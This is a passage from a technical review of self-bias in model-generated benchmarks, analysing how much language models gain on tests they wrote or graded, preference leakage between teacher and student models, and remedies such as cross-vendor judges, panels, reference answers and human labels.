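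*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) uses a loop in which one model plays three roles. The "teacher" writes a short problem, usually a passage with one sentence that doesn't fit. The "orchestrator" checks that the problem is clear and has one answer, and the "student" tries to solve it. If the student succeeds, the teacher writes a harder version. The loop ends when the student fails or the attempts run out. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each produced 700 problems this way.

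Yoa and colleagues calculated a bias index for each model family, which is the average accuracy of the family's models on its own test minus that of all other models. They report −0.53 for GPT, −0.24 for Gemini, 2.00 for Claude and −0.57 for Llama, and conclude that no family has an advantage. But applying their formula to their published accuracies gives +13.9 for GPT, −4.8 for Gemini, −9.1 for Claude and +4.3 for Llama.

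These larger numbers don't show self-bias either, because the index doesn't account for how good the models are. Two of the twelve tested models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored very poorly on every test. On one task with five options, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored as low as 2%, far below chance, which suggests that the grader failed to parse its answers. Including these two models makes the Gemini and Claude families look weak and the GPT family look strong.

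The four models that wrote the tests allow a fairer comparison. The table gives their accuracy on the final problems. The last two rows show each writer's excess on its own test for the first and final versions of the problems, calculated with the formula at the start of this section.

| | GPT-4o's test | Gemini's test | Claude's test | Llama's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | **72.4** | 44.7 | 62.7 | 44.0 |
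| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.9 | **44.3** | 61.9 | 57.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.9 | 47.4 | **63.3** | 56.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.4 | 43.6 | 64.6 | **51.4** |
| Writer's excess, first versions | +1.1 | +0.6 | +1.3 | +1.8 |
| Writer's excess, final versions | +2.3 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −0.7 |

All four writers had a small advantage on the first versions, 1.2 points on average. After the loop had made the problems harder, the average advantage was −0.4 points. This would be expected if writing the problems raises a model's score and keeping the ones it failed lowers it. The evidence is only suggestive, because the averages have standard errors of up to about 0.5 and 0.8 points.

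GPT-4o's remaining excess comes mostly from its very low score on Llama's test. Without Llama and its test, the excess for each of the other three writers is within half a point of zero.

On the problems that Llama 3.1 70B wrote for the task of finding an ambiguous reference, weaker models beat stronger ones in three families. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 72% and GPT-4o 39%, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite scored 82% and the larger Flash 60%, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 78% and the 70B model 59%. Faulty or ambiguous problems are a more likely explanation for these results than self-bias.

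### A change of writer that moved two models

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. Its benchmark tests how well models judge conversations. Each item is a pair of conversations about the same document, one of which has a flaw planted in a single turn, such as an invented answer or an unnecessary refusal. To get credit, the tested model must correctly identify the better conversation, the location of the flaw and which of seven types the flaw belongs to.

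GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations for the published benchmark and checked them. To see whether this had helped it, Tang and colleagues repeated the procedure with Claude Opus 4.7 as the writer and tested the same 21 judges:

| | GPT-5.5 writes | Opus 4.7 writes |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the final set | 652 | 107 |
| Rank of GPT-5.5 | 2 | 7 |
| Rank of Opus 4.7 | 11 | 3 |
| Rank of Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1 |

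One of the places GPT-5.5 lost was to Opus 4.7. Among the other 19 judges, the number ahead of GPT-5.5 rose from one to five, and the number ahead of Opus 4.7 fell from nine to two. The second set was much smaller and still included its most dubious pairs, so the exact ranks are uncertain. But a general change in difficulty can't easily explain why each model did better when it was the writer.

The ratings behind the ranks show the size of the effect more clearly. Tang and colleagues used the Elo scale, which rates judges and items together, much as item response theory does. A judge rated 400 points above an item has ten-to-one odds of getting it right. If the other judges' ratings stayed the same, each of the two models moved by about 200 points, enough to raise a judge's chance of getting an evenly matched item right from 50% to 76%.

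The other 19 judges kept almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.979, so none can have moved more than four places. They include other models from both writers' families, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so any benefit to the rest of a writer's family was much smaller than the benefit to the writer.

The writer's advantage probably comes from recognising flaws it would have planted itself, or from distinguishing flaw types the same way when it answers as when it wrote. A preference for its own prose can't explain the advantage, because the same model wrote both conversations in each pair. GPT-5.5 apparently also checked the pairs that Opus 4.7 wrote, so its seventh place may still be slightly too high. With only two writers, there is no neutral test of where either model ranks. Tang and colleagues concluded that Opus 4.7 ranked below the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 because it deliberates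 too little, but their own experiment suggests that who wrote the test was part of the reason.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the quality of the answer keys. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, o3-mini judged about 12% of the raw keys to be wrong, enough that wrong keys could have a large effect. Zheng and colleagues had a separate model flag ambiguous and miskeyed questions, and dropped about 11% of all questions. In an audit of 146 questions, two human raters between them found a fatal flaw in five (3.4%). Wrong keys could therefore produce only small gains, and the measured gaps were small.

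Other experiments with reliable answer keys also found little evidence that models do better on their own questions. *ProMQA* (2024) uses questions about recordings of people carrying out step-by-step tasks. People verified the questions and answers, and models did no better on questions they had written. The models wrote the questions from text alone but had to answer them using images, which may also have removed any advantage. *SemVerBench* (2026) tests models on the rules for deciding which versions of a software package are acceptable, and two independent programs determined the answers. No model did significantly better on its own family's questions.

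But good answer keys can't be the whole explanation, because *RankJudge* found the largest effect even though its instructions to the writer fixed the answers in advance. The type of task probably matters too. A judge has to decide whether a reply counts as evasive or disorganised, and two models can reasonably disagree about that. Exact questions in computer science leave less to interpretation. Yoa and colleagues also had models plant flaws for others to find, but they asked only which sentence or option was wrong, not what kind of flaw it was. They also kept problems the writer had failed, which puts the writer at a disadvantage.

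The baselines also differ, so a self-bias of 0.103 relative to a group average, a gap of 2.6 percentage points and a fall of five ranks aren't directly comparable. When models have similar scores, a small difference in ability can also move one of them several places. In *RankJudge*'s published ranking, only 93 Elo points separate third place from ninth.

With few models, one outlier can change the conclusion. The eight family gaps in Zheng and colleagues' computer science test average −0.6 points, but excluding Claude raises the average to +0.7.

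Some of the negative results come from experiments too small to detect a moderate effect. *SemVerBench* has 60 questions from each family. GPT-4.1 scored 10 points higher on its own family's questions than on those from other models, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.10). If models score around 80%, the true advantage would have to be about 18 points for a test this size to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

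*Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) gives better evidence about family effects from a larger experiment, in which three models each wrote 560 questions about retail data. Gemma-4-31B beat the average model by about 11 points on the questions written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is also a Google model, and by about 8 on the others. Qwen3.6-35B did about a point worse, relative to the average, on questions from its own family than on the others. A regression that controlled for question difficulty and model ability found no significant advantage for any family. This is consistent with the small family effects in *RankJudge*. But the tested models were from the same families as the writers, not the writers themselves, so the experiment gives little evidence about how much a model gains on questions it wrote.

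*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) used a similar kind of regression and did find bias. It studied search-system tests in which models had written the queries, the relevance labels or both. Relevance labels, like flaw types, involve judgment.

### Effects that stay mixed together

If a model writes questions on subjects it is good at, its high score on them may be accurate. Whether this counts as bias depends on what the test was meant to cover, which a crossed table can't show. Models seem to cover different material even within the same subject. When four models wrote questions in the same 20 domains for *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner* (2023), each model's questions formed a different pattern within each domain's cluster.

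A crossed table also can't reveal a bias that all the writers share. If every model avoids the same difficult subject or writes the same wrong key, scores change across the whole table and the diagonal doesn't stand out. Finding such a bias requires questions or keys that people write or a program computes, independently of the models in the table.

Related models cause a milder form of this problem. Three of Yuan and colleagues' seven models have Qwen ancestry. If they make some of the same mistakes, each gains a little on the others' tests as well as its own, which narrows the gap between its scores on its own test and on theirs.

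When one model has several jobs, the diagonal combines the effects of all of them. A model that also grades the answers may gain in yet another way, which *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) treats as a separate source of bias. Yoa and colleagues ran one experiment that split the roles in their loop. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the problems, GPT-4o checked them and Gemini 2.0 Flash was the target. They compared seven models' scores on this test with their averages on the four original tests:

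| | Original tests | Roles split | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (target) | 58.9 | 54.6 | −4.4 |
| GPT-4o (checker) | 56.0 | 57.6 | +1.6 |
| Average of the other five | 47.9 | 46.8 | −1.1 |

The target lost the most and dropped from first place to third, while the checker, GPT-4o, gained the most and rose from third to first, although Yoa and colleagues describe the ranking as broadly preserved. Selecting problems that the target failed would produce a loss like this. The checker's gain could mean that GPT-4o approved problems it found clear and rejected those it misunderstood, which would be a further source of bias. One test is too little to establish either effect, and separating them would require giving each model each role in turn.

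## Experiments in which the writing model also grades

In their experiment with seven test writers, Yuan and colleagues scored responses against answer keys, so a model could gain only through the test it had written. When a task has no answer key, the model that wrote the test often grades the responses too. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much a model gains from writing the test, from grading the responses, and from doing both.

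### Three models that test one another

The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, and the main task was translation. For each language direction, each model wrote 200 short texts from prompts that set the topic, style and length. All three models translated every text, and the model that had written the text graded the translations from 1 to 6. Xu and colleagues concentrated on translation into English from four languages with comparatively little training text, Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, because scores in bigger languages are too close together. From Chinese into English, for example, the average grades ran from 5.5 to 6.0, and no model led on its own test by more than 0.05.

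They turned the grades for each text into ranks, with 1 for the best translation, and defined

bias = model's average rank on its own test − mean of its average ranks on the other models' tests

A low rank is good, so a negative value means that a model favours itself. These are the averages over the four languages:

| | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
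| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **1.222** | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | **1.222** | 1.506 | −0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | **1.123** | −0.550 |

Each model ranks first on its own test, and Claude ranks last on the other two. Of the 12 model-language combinations, only Gemini with Kurdish shows no self-favouring (+0.005).

The formula exaggerates the bias because it treats a model's rank on the other two models' tests as its true rank. Suppose the three models are equally good and each test lifts its author by x places. Without ties, the ranks on a test add up to 6, so the other two models must drop by x/2 each, and the formula gives −1.5x instead of −x.

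The ranks in the table add up to only 4.1 to 4.5 per test, evidently because tied models share the better place. More ties therefore make all three models look better, and Claude's test has the most ties. Predicting each diagonal value from the six off-diagonal values accounts for this, and gives a bias of about −0.16 for Gemini, −0.43 for GPT-4.1 and −0.51 for Claude. All three still favour themselves, but GPT-4.1 does so nearly as much as Claude. These estimates are rough, and they can't show which ranking is right, since the other two models may make the same mistake. The study has no human ratings of the translations, which would provide a neutral standard.

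### Grading matters more than writing

Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of writing by scoring the translations with Google's MetricX instead of the model that wrote the texts. They isolated the effect of grading by using human-written texts from FLORES-200, an existing translation benchmark.

| | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grades only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
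| Writes and grades | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and grading compound. Claude's results fit this, since its bias when it did both was larger than the sum of its biases from each role alone. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 were less biased when they did both than when they only graded. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the texts differ, but they give little reason to think that the two biases generally reinforce each other. For all three models, grading alone produced more bias than writing alone.

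Using a Google measure to score a Google model might seem to tilt the first row, but GPT-4.1 gained the most there.

Asking the writing model for a reference translation creates a further problem, because the model apparently avoids sentences that are hard for it to translate. When Gemini had to supply a reference with each Bemba text, its MetricX error score fell from 8.5 to 2.7. The scores for GPT-4.1 and Claude also fell, but by much less. Without the references, the bias in Bemba was still −0.52 for Gemini, −0.25 for GPT-4.1 and −0.76 for Claude.

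### Repetitive texts in less common languages

Xu and colleagues suspected that each model falls back on a few familiar phrases in a language it knows poorly, and then handles those phrases better than its rivals do. To measure this they built on chrF, the measure of shared character sequences. Their chrF@K works as follows:

1. Take one text by model A and calculate its chrF with every text by model B, leaving out the text itself if A and B are the same model.
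2. Average the K highest values. They used K = 5.
3. Average the results over all of A's texts.

In Bemba, each model's texts were more similar to its own other texts than to either rival's. On a 100-point scale, the margin over the closer rival was 3.1 points for Gemini, 5.5 for GPT-4.1 and 2.2 for Claude. When the models wrote in English for translation into Bemba, the margins were only 0.3, 1.9 and 0.1, in the same order.

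About 22% of Gemini's texts in Bemba and Aymara and 6% of GPT-4.1's contained long repetitions, while none of Claude's did. In one Aymara passage about mobile phones, Gemini repeated a single word dozens of times. It then translated the whole string as "carrying out various other activities", which would look like a fine translation to a grader. Gemini hid the repetition in its own texts this way somewhat more often than the other two models did. But this can't fully explain the writing bias, because GPT-4.1 had fewer repetitive texts than Gemini and a larger bias.

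As a remedy, Xu and colleagues tried keeping only the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts, meaning those with the lowest chrF@K. For comparison, they also scored the 50 most repetitive texts and 50 random ones:

| | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes only: most repetitive | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| Writes only: random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| Writes only: most varied | −0.170 | −0.195 | +0.045 |
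| Writes and grades: most repetitive | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| Writes and grades: random | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| Writes and grades: most varied | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

With an outside scorer, the varied texts removed Claude's bias and cut the other two models' bias by almost a fifth compared with random texts. When the writer also graded, only Gemini's bias fell noticeably. Filtering for variety requires writing four times as many texts as the test needs, and it does little to reduce the larger source of bias.

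#### English texts and chat

The bias nearly vanished when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara. The six values ran from −0.15 to +0.14 and averaged zero. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the models' skill in English, which leaves fewer telltale patterns in the texts. But the bias from grading alone also differed by direction, from −0.44 to −0.30 for translations into English and from −0.11 to +0.10 for translations out of it. People wrote all of those texts, so the models' poor writing in Bemba can't explain this difference. The language of the translations may matter as well, perhaps because a model has firmer preferences about English prose than about Bemba.

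They repeated the test with chatbots, having each model write prompts for an assistant and grade the replies. In English, the bias was near zero for Gemini (−0.018) and Claude (+0.005), but −0.205 for GPT-4.1. With Bemba prompts, the bias grew to −0.385 for Gemini and −0.180 for Claude and stayed about the same for GPT-4.1, at −0.218. About half of GPT-4.1's English figure may come from ties, because the other two models also ranked 0.11 to 0.12 places better on its test than on the other tests.

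These biases matter most when comparing models with similar scores. In Bemba, all three models' tests ranked the same three open models in the same order, with Gemma 3 first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 third. None of these open models had written or graded anything, and the gaps between their scores were wide.

### Why judges prefer their own answers

A judge that prefers its own answers may be right to do so. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, general knowledge and programming questions with known answers. In the study, 11 models compared their own answers with those of seven others. When exactly one of the two answers was right and the judge chose its own, the two strongest judges, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B, were correct 95% to 97% of the time in mathematics and 81% to 89% of the time on the other tasks.

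Yet when Qwen2.5-72B's own mathematics answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both findings can hold because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one. Suppose that in 100 comparisons where only one answer is right, the judge's own answer is right in 96 and wrong in four. If it chooses its own answer in 94 of the 96 and in three or four of the other four, about 97% of those choices are correct.

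This is a serious problem for difficult benchmarks, because a loop that keeps hard questions also keeps the ones the judge is most likely to misgrade.

A judge model that makes a mistake when answering a question may repeat it when grading, and would then reward any answer with the same mistake, even if it has no preference for its own style. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) compared earlier findings of self-preference with a baseline for how error-prone each judge is in general. About half of the findings remained statistically significant. Repeated mistakes and style preference both inflate the model's benchmark score, but they need different remedies, because rewriting answers to hide their style won't correct a judge's factual mistakes.

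#### Objective criteria

One might hope to avoid the problem by replacing an overall grade with a checklist. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 models that graded one another against rubrics, lists of yes-or-no criteria. For some tasks, a program could check every criterion, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a particular test. They measured

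ratio = judge's false passes for its own failures / its average false passes for unrelated models' failures

with both terms as rates, so that 1 means no self-preference. On instruction-following tasks, 11 of the 12 judges were above 1, but only two significantly so. On programming tasks the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for the open model GPT-OSS 120B, about 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and slightly below 1 for Qwen3 235B.

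GPT-5's ratio is so large partly because 97% of its verdicts were correct. It must have passed very few faulty programs by other models, which made the ratio's denominator small. A strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only programs that were about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. That is still large, but this comparison can't distinguish a preference for its own code from a repeated misreading of the task.

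They also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with nearly 49,000 grading criteria, many of them matters of opinion. A majority vote of five judges served as the ground truth. After correction for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B by 10.9. Gemma's figure is probably less alarming than it looks, because six other judges also overrated it, by 3 to 5 points, and as a judge it underrated the strongest model, GPT-5, by 12.5. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones will narrow the gaps between models, which raises its own score if it's also a weak model. The Llama judges showed no clear self-preference on this test.

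#### A test that found no own-model premium

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed a study in which five models chose between human and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. Each model judged texts by all five, so the data form tables that cross judges with writers, like those for test writers. A model chose its own text over the human one 1.9 percentage points more often than predicted from the rest of the table (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The reanalysis would almost certainly have detected a self-preference of five points, but could have missed one of two or three.

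This is good evidence against a large effect in that setting. But the models never had to choose between two models' texts, as a judge on a leaderboard does. All five models also date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin discloses owning a company whose business depends on the answer.

All five models did prefer GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones, choosing them 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them only 36% of the time. A preference shared by all judges doesn't show up as self-preference, but it would still favour whichever model writes in the preferred style.

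Results also differ between judges, so a finding about one is weak evidence about another. Żatuchin's review mentions a study in which 20 judges compared answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers and nine marked their own down.

There is less dispute that judges favor models from their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, crossed judges and tested models from four open model families in 9,312 comparisons. A common measure of family preference mostly reflected model quality (correlation 0.95). When they held the tested family fixed and compared judges, each family still scored 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher with its own judges.

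### Judges that favour their students

A judge can also favour models that have learned from it. Developers often train a new model on answers written by a stronger one, and the new model picks up the stronger one's habits. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this favouritism. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of the same base model on each set of answers. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the copies against one another.

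If W is the share of comparisons that a student wins under its own teacher and V its share under the other student's teacher, the excess is

(W − M) / M, where M = (W + V) / 2

and the preference leakage score is the average excess of the two students. With students trained from Mistral 7B, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. For two equally good students, this means that each wins about 62% of the time under its own teacher and 38% under the other's.

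Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The effect was thus almost as strong under inheritance as when the two models were identical, and much weaker when they only belonged to the same family. It also depended on the pair. For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was −0.1% with one base model and 1.7% with another. This may mean that neither judge favoured its student, or that the two judges have similar preferences and each favoured both students. The score can't distinguish these cases because it only measures how far two judges disagree.

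Much of the effect comes from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% under a newer Gemini judge. When asked to recognise their students, the teachers did no better than guessing. Earlier, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that the models best at recognising their own text also preferred it most. Leakage evidently doesn't require recognition, so asking a judge whether it recognises a text is a poor way to check for bias.

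A model that writes and grades a benchmark could therefore help competitors' models that were trained on its output, as well as its own family. The builder usually can't tell which models were, since few developers disclose their training data. Li and colleagues found that the score rose in proportion to the share of the teacher's answers in the training data, with no safe threshold.

### How well the remedies work

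#### Judges from other vendors

*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) describes a system that turns a one-line task description into a benchmark. One model writes the items and a scoring guide, several models answer, and a panel of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google grades the answers. The system can exclude any judge from the same vendor as the model it is grading. Excluding these judges changed no ranking and moved no score by more than 0.016 on a 0-to-1 scale. GPT-4o mini both answered and graded in three specialist tests, and its remaining preference for its own vendor's models was +0.04 in clinical reasoning and −0.04 in both law and drug interactions.

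These results are reassuring, but the test was easy. Each specialist benchmark had 40 items and three candidate models, two of them from OpenAI. The third, a small Llama model, came last every time, so a moderate preference for OpenAI's models could hardly have changed the order.

Excluding related judges also doesn't remove bias from having a model write the test. Xu and colleagues still found a bias of 0.09 to 0.24 places when they used MetricX as an outside scorer. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) suggests a stricter rule, reserving one model family for grading and never testing it, but warns that bias may persist because models share training data. Preference leakage lends some support to that warning, since a tested model from another company may have learned from the reserved family.

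#### Several judges

Averaging over several judges dilutes one judge's bias, just as mixing several writers' questions does. If one judge in a panel of five gave 4.6 extra points and the other four were neutral, the average would rise by 0.9 points. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges from different model families on the instruction-following tasks. Self-preference fell, though not to zero, and accuracy stayed the same or improved.

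The choice of judges matters more than their number. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the panel's members altered 18.5% of the pairwise results relative to a panel balanced by model family. In Apartsin and Aperstein's tests, a reliability measure fell from 0.70 with two judges to 0.40 with four because the extra judges were weak.

Apartsin and Aperstein therefore give more weight to judges that agree with the rest of the panel. This worked well with six judges that scored at random and four normal ones. But when they added five judges that all made the same error, those five became the consensus and the ranking reversed. So the near-identical rankings by different judges in EmergentTTS-Eval could reflect a shared preference.

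#### Answer keys and reference answers

A judge's preferences have little effect on grading when it has a correct answer key, and none when a program grades by running tests. Objective criteria alone don't remove this effect, as the programming results show, because the judge still has to decide whether a response meets them.

For longer answers, a builder can compare responses with reference answers instead of using a judge, but if models write the references, this introduces a similar bias. *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (Loem, Imajo and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test models in Khmer, the official language of Cambodia. A native speaker wrote 50 questions, and nine models from different families wrote 18,274 reference answers. The score depends on whether a response contains required keywords and how many short character sequences it shares with the references.

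When Loem and colleagues included a model's own references, its score rose by up to 0.04, and eight of the 19 models changed rank. Most of these changes moved models that had written references above models that hadn't. Removing a family's references from a smaller pool lowered the writing model's score by 0.03 to 0.05, while replacing another family's references changed that score by less than 0.01. Newer models from the same family also scored lower, most clearly for GPT, Gemini and Claude.

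The published ranking therefore leaves out each model's own references, an easy change that any benchmark builder could copy. This fix doesn't remove the family effect. For example, GPT-6 Sol still benefits from references written by GPT-5.6 Sol, while GPT-5.6 Sol does not.

The reference answers may also be wrong. In a separate check of answers by Gemma 4 31B, one of the nine models, a human reviewer found that only 52% of those that had passed the automatic filters were valid. Nobody has checked the main pool by hand.

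#### Human labels

Human judgments can show whether a judge's preference is deserved. Li and colleagues collected pairs of answers that people had already compared, with one answer in each pair from a student of GPT-4. The judge wrongly favoured the student more often than it wrongly favoured the opponent, by 17.8 percentage points. Warning the judge about bias, paraphrasing the answers and applying one automatic correction each increased this gap slightly, and having the judge reason first reduced it only to 15.6 points. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

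Reasoning helped more on Chen and colleagues' mathematics questions, where working through a problem can expose a mistake. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning did not change self-preference on instruction-following tasks.

A small set of human labels may still be too coarse to separate closely matched models. For the Khmer test, the native speaker rated 240 responses from six models, four leading and two small. The speaker's ranking of the six models had a correlation of 0.94 with the benchmark's. But when two leading models answered the same question, the benchmark and the speaker agreed on which answer was better only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

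## Score analyses of finished benchmarks

Few builders run experiments that change the question writer or the judge. But if they recorded which model wrote each question, anyone can use the finished benchmark's scores to check whether models do better on questions written by a model from their own family. Researchers can also run the same models on a human-written test and see whether the ranking stays the same.

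### Subtracting ability and difficulty

Benchmark builders usually choose very strong models as generators, so generator families tend to lead a ranking whether or not writing the items helped them. Comparing a family's score on its own items with its score on other items avoids that problem, but the result depends on how hard each generator's items are, as in the crossed experiments.

A two-by-two table corrects for both, and is the smallest version of the crossed design. In this invented example, a model from family A wrote the first set of items and unrelated models wrote the second:

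| | A's items | Other items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model from family A | 84% | 74% | +10 |
| Unrelated model | 70% | 60% | +10 |
| Lead of A's model | +14 | +14 | 0 |

A's model leads by 14 points on A's items and scores 10 points higher on them than on the others. Either number alone looks like an own-family advantage. But A's model also leads by 14 points on the other items, so it is simply the better model, and the unrelated model also finds A's items easier. The corrected advantage is

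(84 − 74) − (70 − 60) = 0

The subtraction assumes that easier items add the same number of points to every model's score, which can't hold near the top of the scale. Suppose A's model scores 96% and 90% on the two sets, and the unrelated model scores 80% and 60%. The formula gives 6 − 20 = −14, which looks like a heavy penalty for A. But the ratio of right to wrong answers rises from 9 to 24 for A's model and from 1.5 to 4 for the other, a factor of 2.67 in both cases. Subtracting the logarithms of these ratios is safer when models differ a lot in ability.

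### Retail questions

The correction can change the sign of a result. In *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources*, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini models wrote the questions, and the published scores give this table for the Qwen family:

| | Qwen's questions | Other questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Qwen models | 36.6% | 38.6% | −2.0 |
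| Seven other models | 40.3% | 43.3% | −3.0 |

The Qwen models did worse on their own family's questions, but the other models did worse still, so Qwen's corrected advantage is +1.0 points. The study's regression made the same correction for all three families at once and found no significant advantage. It estimated +1.0 points for Qwen, −1.1 for DeepSeek and −2.8 for Gemini.

The Gemini result rests on a single model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, and depends on which models count as part of the family. Simple subtraction gives −2.5 points for that model alone. Counting Gemma-4-31B, another Google model, as part of the family changes the result to +0.4.

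One of the question writers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was also among the ten models tested. It scored about 4 points lower on its own questions than expected from its other results, but with 560 questions the gap could easily be due to chance. The questions had passed checks by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and three human reviewers, who had to approve each question unanimously. Few wrong answer keys can have remained after these checks, which removes what Yuan and colleagues found to be the largest source of self-bias.

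### Questions about motives

The same models helped to build every item in *MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026), so the paper compares two kinds of question rather than different writers. The benchmark tells stories in pictures and asks why a character did something. Grok and Gemini models picked out the actions to ask about, and human annotators decided the answers. For half of the questions, the options are fixed categories from two psychological theories, such as "safety" or "curiosity". For the other half, Grok and Gemini wrote options to fit the story.

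Grok-4.1-Fast and Gemini-3-Flash outscored the other six tested models by an average of 5.88 percentage points. If the model-written options had helped them, their lead should have been larger on the second kind of question. It was only 0.77 points larger (95% interval −0.42 to 1.95), and with partial credit for partly correct answers, it was 1.99 points smaller.

This is fair evidence that the wording of the options didn't help much. It can't rule out an advantage from the earlier step, in which Grok and Gemini chose the actions, because both kinds of question use the same actions. If the two models chose actions that they found easy to interpret, their scores would rise on both kinds of question, and the increase would look like ability after the subtraction.

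The 5.88-point lead also depends heavily on one weak competitor, Nemotron-Nano-12B, which answered only 8.4% of the questions exactly right. In the published overall scores, the two generator families lead the other six models by 6.3 points, but by only 2.5 points if Nemotron is excluded. Phi-4, a Microsoft model that was not used to build the benchmark, had the highest exact score (39.2%).

Eight models are also too few for a firm conclusion about families. Grok scored about 15 points lower on the model-written options than on the fixed categories, while Gemini scored 2 points higher. Among the other six models, the difference ranged from −25 to +9. The published interval is far too narrow to reflect this variation, so it must mainly describe uncertainty about the questions.

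Chung and colleagues also ran a permutation test, which checks whether the result would be unusual if the label "generator family" were assigned at random. The result was not unusual (p = 0.93). But the eight models come from six developers, and there are only 15 ways to label two of the six as generator families. If the test shuffles whole families, the smallest possible p-value is 1/15, or about 0.07.

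### A small average with large gaps

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, found almost no own-family advantage on average, but two very large ones in individual models. Their benchmark tests agents that use outside tools, such as databases and financial data services. One model, the explorer, pursues a goal on live servers. A model from a different family turns the record of a successful run into a task, with a list of effects that a solution must produce. The tested agent works with a replay of the recorded servers, and a program, rather than a judge, checks for those effects. A task counts as solved only if the agent succeeds in all three attempts.

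Of the 24 tested models, 17 had relatives that had written some of the 750 tasks. On average, these 17 solved 0.5 percentage points more of their own family's tasks than of the rest, and Kamiński and colleagues conclude that there is no systematic self-preference. These are the largest gaps in each direction:

| | Own family's tasks solved | Other tasks solved | Gap | Own-family tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
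| GPT-5.4 mini | 52.2% | 24.0% | +28.2 | about 46 |
| GLM-5.1 | 71.9% | 46.4% | +25.5 | about 114 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 41.8% | −18.5 | about 30 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 24.0% | 43.0% | −19.0 | about 25 |

The published percentages imply the task counts in the last column. With 25 or 30 tasks, chance can easily move a score by 15 points, so the two negative gaps may be mostly noise. The two positive gaps are too large to be mostly noise, particularly GLM-5.1's, which is more than five times its standard error.

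A near-zero average is therefore little reassurance to someone deciding whether to use GLM-5.1, which came second overall. The average is also less certain than it looks, because six of the 17 models are Qwen models that took the same Qwen-written tasks and are hardly six separate observations. If each of the ten model families counts once, the average gap is +2.0 points, with a 95% interval from about −9 to +13, which is compatible with either no advantage or a large one.

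#### What the largest gap means

The gaps aren't corrected for difficulty, so GLM's tasks may be easier for every model, possibly because they contain fewer defects. In 104 of the 750 tasks, the recorded solution doesn't meet the task's own requirements, and dropping these tasks raised every model's score by about six points. Tasks from a model that made no such mistakes would therefore seem easier than average, but six points wouldn't account for a gap of 25.

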